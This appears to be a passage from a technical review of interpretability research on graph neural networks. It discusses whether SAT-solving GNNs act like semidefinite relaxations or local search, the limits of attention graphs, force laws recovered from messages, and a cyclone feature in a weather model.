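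Mojžíšek and colleagues trained several similar networks, mostly on a more compact graph with one node per variable and edges marked positive or negative. The variables' vectors start out random and gradually separate into two clusters. As they separate, the number of unsatisfied clauses drops quickly at first, then more slowly. In 40-variable formulas, a random assignment leaves about 21 of 228 clauses unsatisfied, while one of the trained networks left 0.98 on average. The best possible average is 0.5, since half of the formulas are unsatisfiable and any assignment to them leaves at least one clause unsatisfied. Mojžíšek and colleagues interpret this behaviour as continuous optimisation that resembles a semidefinite relaxation.

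Such a relaxation starts by giving each variable a number yᵢ that is either 1 or −1. An extra number y₀ stands for "true", and variable i is true if yᵢ equals y₀. The clause "xᵢ or xⱼ" then has the value

( 3 + y₀yᵢ + y₀yⱼ − yᵢyⱼ ) / 4

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sum over all clauses is the number of satisfied clauses, but finding the assignment that maximises it is hard. The relaxation makes the problem easier by letting each y be a unit vector, with inner products in place of the ordinary products. An inner product of unit vectors is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. After solving this easier problem, one rounds the vectors, for example by making a variable true if its inner product with y₀ is positive. For clauses of at most two literals, rounding with a random plane satisfies on average at least 87.8% of the largest possible number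 of clauses.

For the three clauses in the first example, the sum is

( 7 − y₀·y₁ − y₀·y₂ − y₁·y₂ ) / 4

The sum is largest when the three vectors are 120 degrees apart. Every inner product is then −1/2 and the sum is 2.125, slightly more than the maximum of two clauses that a real assignment can satisfy. Both variables have a negative inner product with y₀, so both become false, which satisfies two clauses.

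The networks of Mojžíšek and colleagues rescale every vector to unit length after each round, so their states have the same form as those of the semidefinite relaxation. The relaxation is convex, but the researchers think the networks' implicit objective is not, meaning that it can have local optima where no small change helps even though a better solution exists elsewhere. They observed that a network could get stuck and that different random starts could lead to different solutions. These observations don't fully establish that the objective is non-convex, because a convex problem can also have several equally good solutions, and rounding any of them can leave clauses unsatisfied.

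Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, compared a simplified NeuroSAT with the relaxation. They ran it on several hundred formulas with two-literal clauses and computed the relaxation's sum from the network's vectors after every round. For y₀, they used the average vector of true literals. The sum rose over the rounds and ended somewhat below a dedicated solver's value. Further optimisation closed most of these gaps, mainly by changing the inner products with y₀, so a poor estimate of y₀ may have caused part of them.

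However, a rising sum is weak evidence for the relaxation. Random vectors have inner products close to 0 on average, which gives each two-literal clause a value of about 3/4. Two opposite clusters that encode a satisfying assignment give every clause a value of 1. The sum therefore rises in any network that starts with random vectors and ends with such clusters, whatever happens in between.

Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that NeuroSAT simply follows a relaxation. Hůla and colleagues wrote a similar objective for clauses of any length. Adjusting the vectors directly to improve this objective, without a network, classified about 65% of formulas correctly. A network trained on the objective reached 73%, and one trained on the yes-or-no label reached 85%, so the second network must have learned either a better objective or a better way of searching. Hůla and colleagues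 acknowledge that they have not determined how the messages and updates improve the vectors.

### Or does it search?

*G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023) compared GNNs with two families of conventional SAT solver. A backtracking solver sets variables one at a time and undoes its choices when they lead to a contradiction. Modern versions also add a "learned clause" that prevents the same contradiction from recurring. A local search solver starts with a complete assignment and changes variables to reduce the number of unsatisfied clauses.

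To test for backtracking, Li and colleagues added learned clauses to the formulas. These clauses follow logically from the original ones, so they don't change the solutions, but they let a backtracking solver finish in a few steps. On random formulas with 40 to 200 variables, NeuroSAT classified 78.0% correctly without the added clauses and 84.6% with them. When trained on formulas that included learned clauses, it reached 100%. (The table's caption swaps the two training conditions, but the discussion makes the order clear.) Li and colleagues concluded that ordinary training may not teach GNNs to backtrack.

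The unfamiliar graphs could also explain this result. On random formulas with three literals per clause, a NeuroSAT trained to output assignments solved about 42% of the originals but only 17% of the versions with learned clauses. A solver that reasons from the extra clauses could only benefit from them. A better argument that these GNNs don't backtrack is that they work on a fixed graph, whereas learned clauses change the graph during the search.

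To look for local search, Li and colleagues decoded an assignment after every round. In the early rounds, many variables changed value and the number of unsatisfied clauses fell. Few variables changed in later rounds. The researchers compared this to GSAT, a greedy local search method that flips one variable at a time, although the networks changed many at once. The networks could also get stuck on a wrong assignment.

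Two research groups have thus interpreted nearly the same curves as two different algorithms. Rounding the vectors of a relaxation after each step could also produce these curves. Suppose a variable's inner product with the "true" vector goes from 0.3 to 0.1 to −0.1. The variable's decoded assignment stays the same after the first step and flips after the second, although the inner product fell by 0.2 each time.

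### Telling relaxation from local search

Apart from the test with learned clauses, this evidence consists of clusters and trajectories observed in runs without interventions. Interchange interventions could distinguish between the two explanations, because simple local search depends only on which variables are true, while a relaxation also depends on how close each vector is to "true".

Consider the clauses "x or a" and "not x or b". Suppose x is currently false, and b is true with an inner product of 0.6 with the "true" vector. In the semidefinite relaxation, these clauses push x's vector toward "true" by an amount proportional to (b − a)/4, where a and b stand for the two variables' inner products with "true". The researcher replaces a's vector with one from another run:

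| Inner product of the new vector for a | Truth value of a | Local search | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | true | x stays false | pushes x toward true (+0.1) |
| 1.0 | true | x stays false | pushes x toward false (−0.1) |
| −0.2 | false | x becomes true | pushes x toward true (+0.2) |

The important comparison is between the first two rows, where local search predicts no difference because a is true in both. In NeuroSAT, the researcher would have to replace the vectors of both a and its negation, then read x after the next full round, because the effect reaches x through a clause. If x responded in proportion to a's inner product, that would be evidence for a continuous method, though not necessarily a semidefinite one.

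A cruder test is to round all the vectors partway through a run, keeping only the truth values. Mojžíšek and colleagues did something close to this when they turned their network into a diffusion model, which repeatedly converts its state into a true-or-false assignment and restarts from there. On 100-variable formulas, with about 300 rounds in total, restarting every 20 rounds solved roughly 37% of the satisfiable formulas, and restarting every 42 rounds solved 53%. Their reported accuracies are higher, at 68.7% and 76.7%, because they count every unsatisfiable formula as correct. The loss from frequent rounding suggests that the vectors held useful information beyond the truth values, as they would in a relaxation. But each restart also draws its new assignment partly at random, which could account for some of the loss.

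### What attention graphs leave out

Each attention weight links two nodes of the input, so attention weights might seem to show more directly how a network works. *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs* (El, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) combines all of a network's attention weights into a single "attention graph". It averages the weights over attention heads (parallel sets of weights in one layer) and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. If node i gives node j a weight of 0.6 in the second layer, and j gives k a weight of 0.5 in the first, this route adds 0.3 to the link from k to i.

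Researchers trained small graph transformers to classify papers or web pages in seven datasets of linked documents. They kept only the strongest links in each attention graph, about as many as the input graph had edges, and compared these links with the input edges by F1 score, which is 100% for a perfect match. The score was below 4% in transformers where every node could attend freely to every other, and 28–86% in those with a built-in preference for nearby nodes.

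The low scores are not very surprising, because the unrestricted network, as El and colleagues define it, does not use the edges. It receives only the nodes' features, such as the words on a page, so it could match the edges only if those features revealed them. Ignoring the edges lowered accuracy on the citation network Cora, where linked papers usually share a topic, from about 85% to 69%.

On three sets of university web pages, where linked pages usually belong to different classes, networks with and without the preference for nearby nodes had similar accuracy. For pages from Wisconsin, the two-layer versions scored 78% with the preference and 81% without it. Nodes attended mainly to themselves in the networks with the preference, but in those without it, all the nodes attended strongly to a few "reference nodes". El and colleagues suggest that the network classifies each page by comparing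 it with these reference nodes.

The routes clearly differ, but the algorithms may be the same. Each layer adds the result of attention to the node's existing vector, so both networks could be classifying a page mainly by its own words. The self-attention may also come from the design. The preference for nearby nodes is 1 divided by the path length, which is undefined between a node and itself because the length is zero. A large default value for that case would produce the same self-attention.

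An attention weight also shows only how much of a vector a node takes, not what the vector contains. Suppose a node gives a weight of 0.9 to a reference node that transmits the value 0, and 0.1 to another node that transmits 5. The result is 0.5, all from the second node. El and colleagues note that their method also misses nonlinear steps between layers and may oversimplify by merging heads. To test their explanation, a researcher could replace the vector that a reference node transmits with an average one and count how many classifications change, then do the same to ordinary nodes as a control.

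### Force laws recovered from messages

Physical systems make it easier to say what a message should contain. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained GNNs on simulated systems of four or eight particles to predict each particle's acceleration. The network adds up the messages that reach a particle and computes its acceleration from the total, much as acceleration in Newtonian mechanics is the sum of the forces divided by mass. The training data included accelerations but not the individual forces.

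Cranmer and colleagues compared three types of graph network. Two used messages with 100 components, one with an L1 penalty on the messages and one without. The third used messages with only as many components as the space has dimensions. They selected the two or three message components that varied most and fitted each as a weighted sum of the true force's components. The table gives R² for some of these fits.

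| Simulated force | 100 numbers, no penalty | 100 numbers, L1 penalty | Two or three numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, two dimensions | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gravity-like (1/r²), three dimensions | 0.002 | 0.977 | 0.994 |
| Electric charges, two dimensions | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.947 |
| Electric charges, three dimensions | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.980 |

This fit predicts the messages from the force, whereas a probe would predict the force from the messages. A value near 1 means the selected components contain almost nothing except the force. A value near 0 is harder to interpret, because the force could be spread over many of the 100 components. The penalty was less reliable than using a small message, since it failed for electric charges.

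The researchers then used symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit data, to describe the messages without specifying the form of the force. For springs in two dimensions, it found

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − ( 0.60Δx + 1.37Δy ) / r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the differences in position and r is the distance. Apart from small errors, this equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy) × (1 − 1/r), which is the force of a spring of natural length 1, measured along one fixed direction. As with Bellman-Ford, the design narrows the possibilities considerably. Cranmer and colleagues argue that if the messages have only as many components as the force, they should be a linear transformation of it. The network still had to learn how the force depends on distance.

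Swapping messages between runs would test whether the network uses them as forces. If a particle has mass 2 and the new message represents a force larger by 4, the particle's predicted acceleration should rise by 2 in the direction of that force.

The last step of their method replaces the network's learned functions with the formulas. They did this for a problem with no known formula, predicting how much matter surrounds a clump of dark matter from the clumps nearby. The new formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one designed by hand. In another test, they left the densest 20% of clumps out of training. The network's error was 0.063 on the training data and 0.142 on the excluded clumps, while the formula's was 0.081 and 0.089. The formula therefore predicts unfamiliar clumps better, but it does not describe the network faithfully, since its predictions for those clumps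 differ from the network's. The researchers also refitted the formula's constants to the data instead of to the network's outputs.

### A cyclone feature in a weather model

Researchers have also intervened on GraphCast, a much larger GNN that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps by passing messages over a mesh covering the Earth. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to separate GraphCast's internal vectors into features, one of which corresponded to tropical cyclones. Modifying this feature changed the forecast in a physically plausible way.

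The experiment does not identify the steps by which GraphCast predicts a cyclone. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026), which uses a similar set-up, describes 16 layers, 40,962 mesh nodes and 4,096 possible features per layer, 32 of them active at each node. A change to one feature could pass almost directly to the output or alter many later features used to compute the storm's winds and path. Tracking the change through the later layers would help distinguish these cases. Altering unrelated features by the same amount would show whether the response is specific to the cyclone feature.
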